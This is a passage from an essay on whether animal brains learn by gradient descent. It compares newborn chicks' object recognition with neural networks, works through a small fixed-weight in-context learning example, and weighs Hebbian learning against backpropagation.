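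This weakens the claim that gradient descent always needs far more varied data than a newborn animal gets. It doesn't show that either learner needs little data in total, because one object can supply many training examples. The object completed a turn every six seconds, or about 100,000 turns in a week, so a chick that was awake half the time could have watched 50,000 of them.

The networks also had help from labels. After training, the researchers froze the weights, fitted a simple classifier to some labelled test images, and tested it on others. This shows that the networks' representations contained the necessary information, but the chicks had to use theirs without labels. The convolutional networks had a further advantage because they apply the same filters across the whole image. Transformers have less built-in structure of this kind, but *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than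 Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) found that they too could use the timing of images to learn in the chicks' environment.

Two systems failing in the same way is better evidence that they learn alike than both succeeding, since many different systems might recognise an object. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* reports a similar constraint in artificial networks.

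Networks also did worse than animals in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, which raised chicks with one object on one background, then tested them with new backgrounds and views. All the chicks recognised the object. Artificial chicks controlled by various learning algorithms all failed, because they had learned the object and its background as a single thing. The real chicks may have an innate tendency to separate objects from backgrounds, or a learning method that the algorithms lack, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

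Part of the chicks' head start may come from brain activity before hatching. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) explores this possibility with simulated prenatal input. If such activity trains the visual system, an animal that has never seen light has already learned something, and "innate" abilities need not all be written in the genome.

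### Learning from one example with fixed weights

A very small circuit can do a version of in-context learning. In one family of tasks, for example, the correct output is always the input multiplied by some number, and the number changes from task to task. If an input of 2 should give 6 in one task, the one-weight network, starting from a weight of 0, could reach the correct weight of 3 with one gradient step of size 0.125. It would then give 15 for a new input of 5.

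A circuit with fixed weights can produce the same answer if it holds the example in its activity and calculates

0.25 × old target × old input × new input = 0.25 × 6 × 2 × 5 = 15

If the next task pairs 2 with 8, the same circuit gives 20 for an input of 5, which is again correct, and only the activity has changed. The multiplier of 0.25 works because the example input is always 2, and gradient descent could find it through training on many tasks of this kind. This slow training would produce a circuit that learns each new task from one example.

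Language models are far more complicated than this circuit, and researchers still debate how they learn from examples in their input. But the circuit is enough to show the gap in the speed objection. Someone who tested only the finished circuit would see it learn from one example, and might conclude that many small gradient steps could not have helped produce it. For the same reason, an adult animal's ability to learn in a few trials is weak evidence against gradient descent. It limits what can happen during those trials, but we can infer little from it about the months or years before them.

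The comparison with animals is incomplete, because the circuit loses what it learned as soon as its activity stops. An animal that remembers a shock for days must have stored the memory in a more durable form, perhaps through a few large synaptic changes like those that plateaus cause. A brain could use both methods. Harvard Brain Science Initiative's *How One Glimpse Changes Our Neurons and What We See* (2026) describes recordings from people looking at puzzling black-and-white images. One brief look at the original photograph changed how neurons responded to the same puzzle image. The researchers suggest that back-and-forth processing within the cortex may produce this change without help from memory structures. Yet people can often still see the hidden object months later, which activity alone could not explain.

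### Whether the slow stage follows a gradient

A sceptic can accept all of this and still reject gradient descent in animals. The reply to the speed objection depends on a slow stage of learning, but nobody has shown that this stage follows a gradient in animals. Evolution, random wiring and unsupervised Hebbian learning could supply useful features, separately or together. Christine Grienberger, a neuroscientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, thinks that Hebbian plasticity probably plays a huge part in the brain's initial wiring.

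Direct evidence about this stage is scarce. Meister points out that researchers usually train animals for many weeks before recording from neurons, so the recordings miss most of the change. MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* describes neuron-specific teaching signals, but in mice learning to control a display, not in young animals developing their senses.

Defenders of gradient descent in the brain can repeat O'Reilly's objection that Hebbian learning is too weak to train many layers, but that objection is based on what works in machines. Similar results from chicks and convolutional networks can't show that gradients were necessary either, because all five learning algorithms that Pandey and colleagues compared for their networks use gradient descent.

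Researchers could use the same virtual chambers to make the missing comparison. They could train one network by backpropagation and another by a purely local Hebbian rule, with the same images and starting weights, and see which better predicts the chicks' mistakes on new views. If the Hebbian network did as well, the slow stage would no longer be a reason to think that chicks' brains use gradient descent, though a better result for backpropagation would not prove that they do.
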